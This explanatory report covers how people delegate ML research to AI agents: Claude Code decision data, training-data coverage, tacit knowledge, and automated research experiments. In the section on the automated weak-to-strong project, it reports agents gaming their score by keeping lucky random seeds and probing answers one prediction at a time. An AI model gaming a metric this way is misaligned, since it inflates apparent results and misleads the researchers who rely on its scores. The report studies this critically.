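Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how people and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session, listed its meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. The model also sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write).

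On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when people kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

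Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. The rating was separate from job title, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. Experts got more work out of each instruction, and their sessions ended better:

| Measure | Novice | Higher expertise |
|---|---|---|
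| Claude's actions per prompt | About 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| The same, in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone above novice) |

The success rates adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the user's type of occupation, but the first two rows don't. With similar adjustments, each step up the scale brings 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4x and 1.6x, much less than the raw gaps. Most of the gain in success comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the problem seems to be enough to give usable instructions.

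These results fit the idea that knowing what one wants lowers s and raises p, but part of the link with expertise comes from how it was measured. Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions and what they asked it to verify, which is close to judging the quality of the explanation. Anthropic could not see what happened to the code afterward, and it excluded sessions that ran without a person, where Claude presumably makes more of the decisions.

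Anthropic found that experts did better with an agent, and METR found that familiar tasks went worse with AI. Both can be true because Anthropic measured how often sessions succeeded, not how long the same person would have taken alone. Expertise can make someone better at directing an agent and still reduce the speedup, if it shortens h by more than it shortens the time with the agent. In the loss example, the researcher loses one minute by using AI while her new colleague saves 57, even though she explains the task better.

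### Making explanations shorter

One remedy is to write the context down once. Liang recommends recording conventions, style guides and reusable instructions, and writing tests before delegating. Suppose 5 of the researcher's 8 minutes go to facts that later tasks will also need, and she spends 20 minutes writing them in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Her explanation of the loss change drops to 3 minutes, and the speedup rises from 0.92x to 1.5x. After four such tasks, she has saved as much time as she spent writing the file. The file helps most with small, frequent changes to one codebase, the kind of work on which METR's developers lost time. Someone has to maintain it, though, because an agent that follows an abandoned rule will fail more often than one with no rule.

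An agent can also ask questions, so the researcher doesn't have to foresee every choice. She can answer "should two reports of the same event count as duplicates?" in seconds if the agent shows her the two pages. If she is asleep, the job waits until morning or the agent guesses. Questions help only where the agent can tell that something is missing. In METR's example of backward compatibility, nothing in the code marked the odd line as important, so an agent had no reason to ask about it. If the researcher asked for a short plan before any code, she would have a chance to spot the mistake. Some people already use agents this way, and 14% of the sessions in Anthropic's data went to understanding an existing system or planning a change.

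An agent with access to internal records can do some of the work of finding context. Agents can already do this with code. One developer in the 2025 trial asked Cursor how the project tested a certain feature, and it found a helper function the developer hadn't known existed. With old chat threads, experiment logs and code reviews, an agent might also find out why the team set a folder aside or dropped an experiment. But records often contradict each other, and a person may have to say which decision still stands.

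Another of Liang's simulations illustrates how much human effort shared context could save. Effort is 1.05 units per decision if the agent can infer none of what the person wants. It falls to 0.15 if the agent can infer 90%, and to 0.06 if it can infer 99%, of which 0.05 is verification. The saving depends on the person having already decided what she wants, because an agent can't look up a preference she hasn't formed.

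## Does AI help more with work that resembles its training data?

An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions with guesses, which come largely from its training data. If coverage in that data matters most, AI should speed up ML work most on tasks that use common frameworks and standard patterns, and least on tasks that involve new architectures, a company's private infrastructure or unpublished methods. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) makes this argument about software in general, on the grounds that businesses work mostly on private code while open-source code dominates the training data, and that many functions in a custom library appear only a few times.

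### Why similar examples would help

During pretraining a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it defaults to code that appears in thousands of projects. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model it tested used only 32 to 39 Python libraries across hundreds of varied tasks, and that the three most popular were the same for every model. Reinforcement learning on generated practice tasks can then train the model on work that few people have published, as long as there is a way to score the attempts.

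Coverage is therefore hard to separate from verifiability. Popular code also tends to have good tests, clear documentation and many published answers to its error messages, any of which could explain why agents handle it well. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from across the US economy on eight properties that make reinforcement learning feasible, such as how easily someone can verify the result. A single factor explained 69% of the variation in the ratings. Coverage wasn't one of the eight properties, and the model's overall assessment of a task may have influenced all of its ratings. Still, the result suggests that everyday tasks that differ in only one property would be hard to find.

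### Karpathy and nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a simple chatbot like ChatGPT. Karpathy said coding agents were "net unhelpful" on the project (quoted in Willison, 2025). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents did well on boilerplate because the internet has so many examples of it, but that they kept mistaking nanochat's unusual code for more typical code.

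Karpathy's main example was training on eight chips at once, which requires combining their gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model). PyTorch, a popular ML library, has a standard tool for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine. The models kept suggesting the standard tool instead. They also added error handling that he didn't want and called outdated functions.

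AI helped Karpathy more with two other parts of nanochat. One was code that generates a report, which was closer to boilerplate. The other was a faster Rust version of the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model processes. There is plenty of public Rust code, so training data coverage may explain why AI helped with the tokenizer. But Karpathy also had a Python version that he fully understood, tests to compare the two, and little experience with Rust, so the work would have taken him a long time by hand. Every property in the delegation formula favored using AI for it. On the rest of nanochat, he was the expert and found it slow to type out in English what he wanted.

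Patel asked why the models struggled even with architectural changes that were already in published papers. Karpathy answered that they knew something about these changes but couldn't fit them into his code and its assumptions. He was therefore describing trouble with the context of his code rather than gaps in the training data. But he also said that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", and gave this as a reason to expect slower progress towards AI that automates AI research.

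Karpathy's own practice changed within two months. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 he went from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% to agents. In March 2026 he let an agent experiment on 630 lines of training code for a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together gave an 11% speedup when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. The agent had one file to edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The result shows how far an agent can get in custom code when feedback is quick and clear, but the agent had internet access, so it doesn't show that agents can invent unpublished methods.

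### Rare and new libraries

Several studies have tested the effect of training data coverage more directly by having models write code with libraries that are rare or newer than their training data. They measured how often the code worked, and none timed people.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, compared library versions from before and after December 2023 to find functions that were new or had changed. They generated coding tasks that needed those functions, each with an automatic check, and kept only the tasks that a model failed three times without help. For their main model, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. They then added different kinds of information to the prompt:

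| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

A few examples in the prompt made up for much of the missing training data. The improvement would probably be smaller on a random sample of tasks, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks that the model failed without help and that a stronger model could solve with help. Accuracy fell when the model received the five closest matches from a search instead of information about the right function, even when the right function was among the five.

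*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen and Chen, 2025) studied four less common Python libraries and also found that example code helped more than descriptions or lists of parameters. Letting models look up the documentation improved their performance by 83% to 220%.

Documentation without examples helps much less. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on two libraries first released in 2024 and gave them exact specifications of every function each task needed. With these, the success rate of DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested, rose only from 30% to 39% on one library and from 27% to 38% on the other. Some failures were simple, such as skipping a conversion the specification called for. The researchers then had models write practice tasks for each library, filtered these automatically and trained the models on them, which raised success rates by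 14 to 32 percentage points. A company could do the same for its private code, at least where a program can run the practice solutions and reject the bad ones.

Models can also follow patterns from their training data instead of the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on library changes made after their training data ended. Among the cases where a model failed to use the new version of a function, it ignored the supplied specification in 42% and used the old version in 16%. Karpathy complained about the same problem.

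Most of these models are small or old. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tested eight models, and in 24% of trials the agent never opened the library it had been told to use. More capable models used the libraries more, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

### Problems from after the training cutoff

If models succeed mostly by remembering particular problems, they should do worse on problems published after their training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with different cutoffs on 1,643 multi-step questions that a language model wrote from mathematics and physics papers. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff (95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8). But when models had to fill in missing words in the abstracts of mathematics and physics papers, accuracy mostly fell after the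 cutoff, by about 4 to 5 points in one set of three models. Memory seems to help models recall a text much more than it helps them solve a problem based on it.

*InteractBench* (2026) compared the performance of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on competitive programming problems by release year and found no sudden drop. However, a new problem can closely resemble an old one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for problems equivalent to benchmark questions but worded differently. It found at least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

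Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on equivalents of half of a benchmark's questions. Accuracy on the other half rose by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points on one benchmark when the equivalents were as rare as in real training data. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because the gain came from practice on the same type of problem, not from general skill. It also means a task's publication date is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the task is.

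### Unfamiliar languages with quick feedback

Researchers can vary familiarity while keeping the problem the same by using programming languages that few people use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. In five deliberately strange languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than about 11%. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labeled as Python and 11 labeled as Shakespeare, one of the five strange languages.

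These languages are also hard by design, so the gap mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, shows that more feedback and better tools can close it. They gave agents the same problems in four of the languages, with a workspace where they could run code as often as they liked. The results for GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, come from both studies:

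| What GPT-5.4 had | Problems solved in Brainfuck |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of error messages | 6.2% |
| Agent tools, but it had to write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Agent tools, with no restriction | 98.8% |

With no restriction, GPT-5.4 usually wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. This turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so the agent no longer needed training on Brainfuck, though its training on Python still mattered.

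Weaker agents couldn't do this. Six agents scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which uses popular Python projects, but their averages across the four strange languages ranged from 11% to 99.7%. When Sharma and colleagues described the winning strategy in words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of working helper code, it solved 64. This agrees with the library studies, where examples helped far more than descriptions, and suggests that a team with unusual infrastructure should give its agents working code before writing them a longer manual.

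### Problems that no model had solved

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest flagship model scored 98% in September 2026, so it must have solved many problems that earlier models had failed to solve.

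Two things weaken this as evidence against coverage. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and solutions that Epoch AI used to test GPT-5 Pro. Models may also search the web during the test. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that provided a shortcut.

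A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Astra had produced ten results on open problems, with proofs that the program Lean had checked. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed, and OpenAI chose which ones to announce.

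Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician, picked 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, favoring important and difficult ones. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Human mathematicians haven't solved these problems either, so the low score reflects the problems' difficulty at least as much as their novelty. Together, the results show that AI can sometimes solve problems with no published answer, in a field where a program can check every step.

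### How much coverage still predicts

Two cases from earlier sections don't fit the coverage explanation well. Anthropic's codebase is private, yet Claude writes most of the code that staff merge into it. METR's 2025 trial used large open-source projects, whose code was probably in the training data, and AI slowed the developers down. Neither case is conclusive, and Anthropic's code may resemble the training data anyway, because it uses public languages and libraries and Anthropic may train its models on it. But context and familiarity explain the METR result better than coverage does.

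The delegation formula shows why coverage should matter less when an agent can check its own work. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand, 10 minutes to explain and 10 minutes to check. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time with an unfamiliar library and 80% of the time with a familiar one. If attempts are independent and the agent has a reliable test, the speedups in human attention are:

| | Agent hands over its first attempt | Agent tests up to ten attempts first |
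|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar library | 2x | 5.7x |
| Familiar library | 5.3x | 6x |

In this illustrative calculation, familiarity multiplies the speedup by about 2.7 without the test and by only 1.06 with it. Extra attempts don't always help, though. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored near zero in the strange languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 no matter how many times it was allowed to run its code.

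If a strong agent has examples and a quick test, a task's resemblance to the training data now seems to predict little about whether the agent succeeds. Resemblance predicts more for weaker models and for any model that can't run its code. It should also still affect how long people spend explaining the task, because somebody has to tell the agent about each departure from common practice, as Karpathy did with his gradient routine.

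Nobody seems to have measured how much AI speeds up work that is both unfamiliar and hard to check, which includes much of the research on new architectures. On such work, an agent can't use tests to make up for gaps in its training data, and an expert may have no working examples to give it.

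## What do experienced researchers know that they cannot write down?

An expert who has no working examples to give an agent can try to explain her judgment in words, but she may not be able to. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face or steer through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why some work is hard to automate. A programmer can write a program by hand to do a task only if somebody can state the task's rules, so people keep doing the tasks that nobody can fully explain.

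### Lasers that nobody could build from written instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case in physics where written instructions weren't enough. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser called the TEA laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Several of the scientists had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one.

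One reason was that even the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that followed this advice couldn't make the electrodes. But a British group had filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

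Secrecy also played a part, so the study doesn't show that every missing detail was impossible to write down. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more, and the early articles were published mainly to claim priority. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers. An American group was trying to build a laser from it when Collins wrote, but they still began by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

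*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Russian physicists measured how long vibrations last in a sapphire crystal, and how no Western laboratory could match their results for about 20 years. A Glasgow team succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian scientist. One member of the team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present, so the skill had moved with the person.

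### Hands-on judgment in ML work

Researchers who train models use similar know-how. If the loss in the duplicate-page project stays flat for the first few hundred steps, an experienced researcher knows that the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, is still rising from near zero. A newcomer might conclude that the model isn't learning. The experienced researcher can also guess a workable learning rate for a new model from a few similar ones. If the filter raised the benchmark score by 15 points instead of 0.6, she would suspect that test questions had leaked into the training text. And she runs extra checks whenever someone edits the data loader, because small mistakes there have ruined runs without causing an error message.

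She could explain each of these examples afterward, and people have turned some of this judgment into rules. Karpathy's 2016 course notes, for example, include a section called "Babysitting the learning process". One such rule is that an untrained language model choosing among 50,000 possible next pieces of text should have a loss of about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. A beginner can check the starting loss in seconds, and a value far from 10.8 usually means a mistake in the set-up.

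Other developers have put such know-how into software. *MLToolBench* (2026) examines failed attempts by ML agents, identifies the evidence each agent lacked and introduces tools to supply it. The library has 67 tools, including some that detect when a score has stopped improving. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduces LLMTuna, a program in which a language model proposes settings after reading past scores and, if provided, the training code and notes on how particular settings behave.

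Many raw training logs are also public. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found 19,650 runs in the public trackers of open training projects, and another 1,516 logs in an archive of attempts to train a small model as fast as possible. Many of the logs come with settings and code, but they don't record why researchers ran the experiments or made the choices they did.

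The knowledge that is still hard to write down is mostly about degree, such as how long a loss can stay flat before a researcher should worry. The answer depends on the combination of model, data and settings, and a guide that covered every combination would be too long to use.

### Learning without stated rules

Polanyi's paradox explains why programmers struggle to write rules for this kind of judgment. AI may still be able to acquire it, because machine learning needs examples rather than rules. Programs learned to recognize faces from photographs, though nobody could write down how people do it.

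Collins thought people could pass on some knowledge, such as how to form correct phrases in their native language, only through "apprenticeship and unconscious emulation", because they use it without knowing how. Language models now write correct sentences after training on text. One could call that emulation, but it required only a record of what people had written, not contact with them. Collins has also said that science resembles learning a language or culture, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). If so, models may be able to learn parts of science from text too, as long as the examples are on record.

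Zhao and colleagues tested this for the judgment researchers make when they decide from the start of a run whether it deserves more computing. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to forecast the rest. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than assuming the last observed value would continue, and 1 means it was perfect.

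| Task | Best language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 (best curve-fitting program) |
| Forecast the reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 (best curve-fitting program) |
| Forecast runs that individuals had posted online | 0.31 | 0.07 (best method without a language model) |
| Match two settings to two finished curves | 82% to 86% correct (strongest models) | 50% (guessing) |
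| Catch failing runs early, with one false alarm per five healthy runs | 36% caught | 41% (a simpler program using curve statistics) |

The language models were only slightly better than curve fitting on smooth loss curves, where most of the answer can be predicted from the curve's shape. Their advantage was larger on rewards, and about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead there came from reading the description and code. The models were compared with forecasting programs, so the results don't show whether they judge runs as well as experienced researchers do.

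In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 versions of a small model. In half of them, a code change froze part of the model, but only after the first 20% of training, so the effect wasn't visible in the early curves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured rise was 0.116. Someone who knew only the textbooks might guess that freezing part of a model does harm, but would find it much harder to guess how much.

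Zhao and colleagues then trained small models on logged runs, without anyone having written down how to read a loss curve. After training on fewer than a thousand runs for about an hour on one chip, a 2-billion-parameter model forecast loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5 did. On 129 runs that other people created later, it scored 0.72, against 0.74 for Opus 5.

The same method failed on rewards. On the main reinforcement learning test, none of these models beat simply predicting that the last observed value would continue, and a larger model's score fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as its training set grew. Zhao and colleagues point out that people rarely write up rewards and failed runs. Rewards are also noisy, so the early part of a run may hold little information about the rest, however many examples a model has trained on.

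Better forecasts mainly save computing time. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten past groups of pretraining runs and continued only the run in each group that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. The chosen runs ended with a loss close to the best in their groups, and the method took about two-thirds less computing than training every run. For eight six-hour runs, it would use 14.4 machine-hours instead of 48. The researcher might save only the few minutes it takes to look at eight curves, unless she was waiting for the computers. The forecasts didn't improve the choice of runs in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

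### Guessing a learning rate or searching for one

Choosing settings such as the learning rate has a reputation as an art, but trying many values can replace much of the intuition. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the two approaches on Karpathy's small training script. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, split into five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated everything with three random seeds. Most methods could adjust only 14 settings, while one let a language model edit the code freely. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of new text, so lower is better:

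| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | About 0.991 |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning program | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with CMA-ES, another tuning program | 0.9739 |

TPE records which settings scored well and tries similar ones, without any knowledge of what a learning rate does. The language model that could choose only the settings did worse than random choice because it stayed close to where it began. Although their prompts listed earlier failures, two other methods built on the same language model proposed settings that ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 56% for random choice. *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (2025) shows that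 small models can also propose widely different learning rates in response to the same prompt.

Stronger models did better. Opus 4.6 ran out of memory in only 5% of its trials when editing code, and three seeds were too few to distinguish its score from TPE's. The best result came from combining Opus with CMA-ES, which suggests that Opus had some useful intuition about training that the tuning program lacked. The experiments trained one small model on one dataset, and Ferreira and colleagues did not time people doing the same job.

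The experiment also used human know-how before it began. A program picked values for the 14 settings, but Ferreira and colleagues chose the range for each one, which they say takes some knowledge of the field. They needed to do this only once, and the search then ran without human attention.

Searching works here because each trial is short. Three hundred five-minute trials take 25 hours, but 300 three-week pretraining runs would take about 17 years one after another. Intuition is therefore most useful for very large models, where a researcher gets only a few attempts. Small runs can narrow the range of settings first, to the extent that their results carry over to large ones.

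### Unwritten, unrecorded and hands-on knowledge

Know-how that nobody has written down may still leave a record that an AI system can learn from. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact, and each has a rough equivalent in ML work:

| Collins's term | Meaning | Example from ML work | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Someone withholds details or has no space for them | A company publishes a result but not its mix of training text | Complete, but only inside the company |
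| Mismatched salience | Neither side realizes what the other needs to know | A team shares its settings but not the order of its data | Usually in the code |
| Ostensive | Pointing works where words don't | The kind of wobble in a loss curve that worries an expert | The curve, if someone saved it |
| Unrecognized | Someone does something important without knowing that it matters | A researcher always restarts failed runs in a particular way | Partly in the command history |
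| Uncognized | People do something without knowing how | A feeling that a run has gone wrong | At most the decision and what happened next |

ML work leaves better records than laser building did, because nearly all of it happens on computers. A published paper may omit the equivalent of the banister rail, but the code that produced the result has to contain it. This helps explain why AI systems do so well on CORE-Bench, where they receive the code and data behind a paper.

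An AI system can use such records without anyone explaining them. When Zhao and colleagues added three similar past runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, its forecasting error fell by 39% if the three were chosen from a database of 1,726 runs, and by about 10%, which could be chance, if they were chosen from only 17. Letting models run code and search the literature as agents cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed the skill score by at most 0.11.

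Some knowledge never enters any record. A researcher may stop a run because its sample answers look strange, and leave only a log that ends early. A model trained on many such logs might learn which runs she stops, but not what she saw in the answers. Sparse measurements cause the same problem. Runs that individuals had posted online had about 7 data points, compared with 59 for runs from organized projects, and every forecasting method lost most of its skill on the individuals' runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that failures are hard to predict because the loss alone gives little warning, and that the signs may be in the data, the model's outputs or its internal values. Better logging would turn some of this into usable examples, but nobody can recover what earlier researchers noticed and didn't save.

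Hands-on skill is different because a person gains it by running experiments and seeing what happens. The Glasgow physicists needed to work beside their Russian colleague, but an ML agent can run its own experiments. Each tuning program in Ferreira's study did this in a limited way, learning from hundreds of trials which settings worked for one model. Gaining that much experience with a large model is expensive for both people and agents. A person also remembers what she learned from her last project, while an agent keeps what it learned only if someone stores the records or trains on them.

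### A grid for deciding what to delegate

Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, offers a framework for choosing which research tasks to give to AI. Zhang, a sociologist, rates tasks by their codifiability, meaning how far someone can break them into explicit steps, and by how much tacit knowledge they require. This produces four types of task, to which the last column adds ML equivalents:

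| Type of task | Potential for automation | Tacit knowledge | Example from social science | ML equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | High | Low | Running a regression | Launching a sweep |
| Communication | Medium to high | Medium | Replying to reviewers | Drafting a report on the results |
| Planning | Medium | High | Choosing a method for identifying causes | Choosing a baseline |
| Formulation | Low | Very high | Finding a new research question | Choosing what to study |

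Zhang argues that every stage of research includes both work to delegate and work to keep. This fits ML work well. Within the same stage, launching runs is easy to codify, but deciding which of them are hopeless is much harder to codify.

The framework is conceptual, and Zhang did not test it. Zhang rates seven tasks on codifiability and the need for tacit knowledge, but the need for tacit knowledge generally rises as codifiability falls, so the second rating adds little to the first. The chart of the four types replaces codifiability with the potential for automation, which is what the framework should predict.

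The grid also leaves out whether examples exist and whether a guess can be tested quickly. For ML work, the results on loss curves count against Zhang's claim that AI systems "have no access to the tacit dimension", because logs hold many examples of judgment that nobody had turned into rules. TPE found good settings for a small model without the tacit knowledge that people use to guess a good learning rate, because each trial took five minutes and gave a clear score. The grid also doesn't cover how long a task takes to explain, check or wait for, so it can't predict a speedup by itself.

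Zhang is more persuasive about checking. Like Catalini, he worries that people who stop doing a task will lose the ability to judge it. He also argues that people can't reliably verify work they took no part in producing. That claim is too strong for checking a faster kernel, but more plausible for judging a loss curve that looks slightly wrong. Zhang recommends that researchers regularly do some of the tasks they delegate themselves. For ML researchers, this would mean reading some curves before seeing an agent's assessment.

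## Why do people still choose research directions and design the experiments?

In Zhang's grid, finding a research question has low potential for automation and choosing a method has medium potential. The five properties may explain this difference, and they suggest that people will hand experiment design to AI before they hand over the choice of what to study.

### What the five properties predict

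The researcher with the duplicate-page project chose a direction when she decided to work on training data. She could have spent the same two weeks on a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Once she has a fixed goal, such as the highest benchmark score from a given amount of training, her remaining choices are about experiment design, meaning which filter to try next, what model size to use, and which baseline to compare against.

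| Property | Choosing a direction | Designing experiments toward a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | No agreed check, because good researchers can disagree about whether even a finished project was worth doing | The score rises or it doesn't, within the noise between random seeds |
| Feedback latency | Months or longer | Hours, if the models are small |
| Self-contained context | Depends on the team's plans, its computing budget and what other groups are doing | The goal, the code and earlier results can sit in one folder |
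| Coverage in training data | Papers describe the directions people took and rarely those they rejected | Papers and public logs contain many designs with their results, though few failures |
| Tacit judgment | High | Moderate, because trying several designs can replace some of it |

Better record-keeping would help less with choosing research directions than with designing experiments. If the researcher works on the filter, nobody learns what two weeks on the optimizer would have produced, so even perfect notes contain only one outcome per decision. When she designs experiments, she can run eight filters side by side and see all eight results. Having only one outcome per decision also makes it hard to train a model to choose directions. A company would need to know which ideas turned out well, and *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that such outcomes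 are sparse and arrive long after someone has the idea.

An agent can suggest research directions quickly, but someone has to judge them. If it lists ten in a minute and a researcher needs half an hour to consider each, she spends five hours, which may be longer than she would have taken to choose a direction without the list.

If these properties matter, AI should do well at designing experiments when the results can be scored quickly, badly at choosing problems, and somewhere in between on open-ended investigations.

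### Experiments with a fixed score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them a fixed score. The research question was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with half a billion parameters labeled training examples, making some mistakes, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers, from 0 if it does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

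Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, sharing their findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The conditions suited the agents. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, and they could have a method scored as often as they wanted. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. Some of the agents' gains came from exploiting the score in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. They retried random seeds and kept the lucky ones, and they worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

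The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data, so the result was more than an exploit. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the other strong methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

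*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

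For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both helped and left the model's general abilities intact, so an untested first idea seems to be a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that many trials can replace good judgment than that the agents had better judgment.

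The two projects got different results on whether it helps for people to steer the agents. In the weak-to-strong project, giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction made progress faster and the final score higher. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice and agents kept working on them. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from one researcher's specific idea with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and found similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents in Chen and colleagues' project used a newer model and began by reading a shared survey of the literature, either of which might have made up for the lack of guidance.

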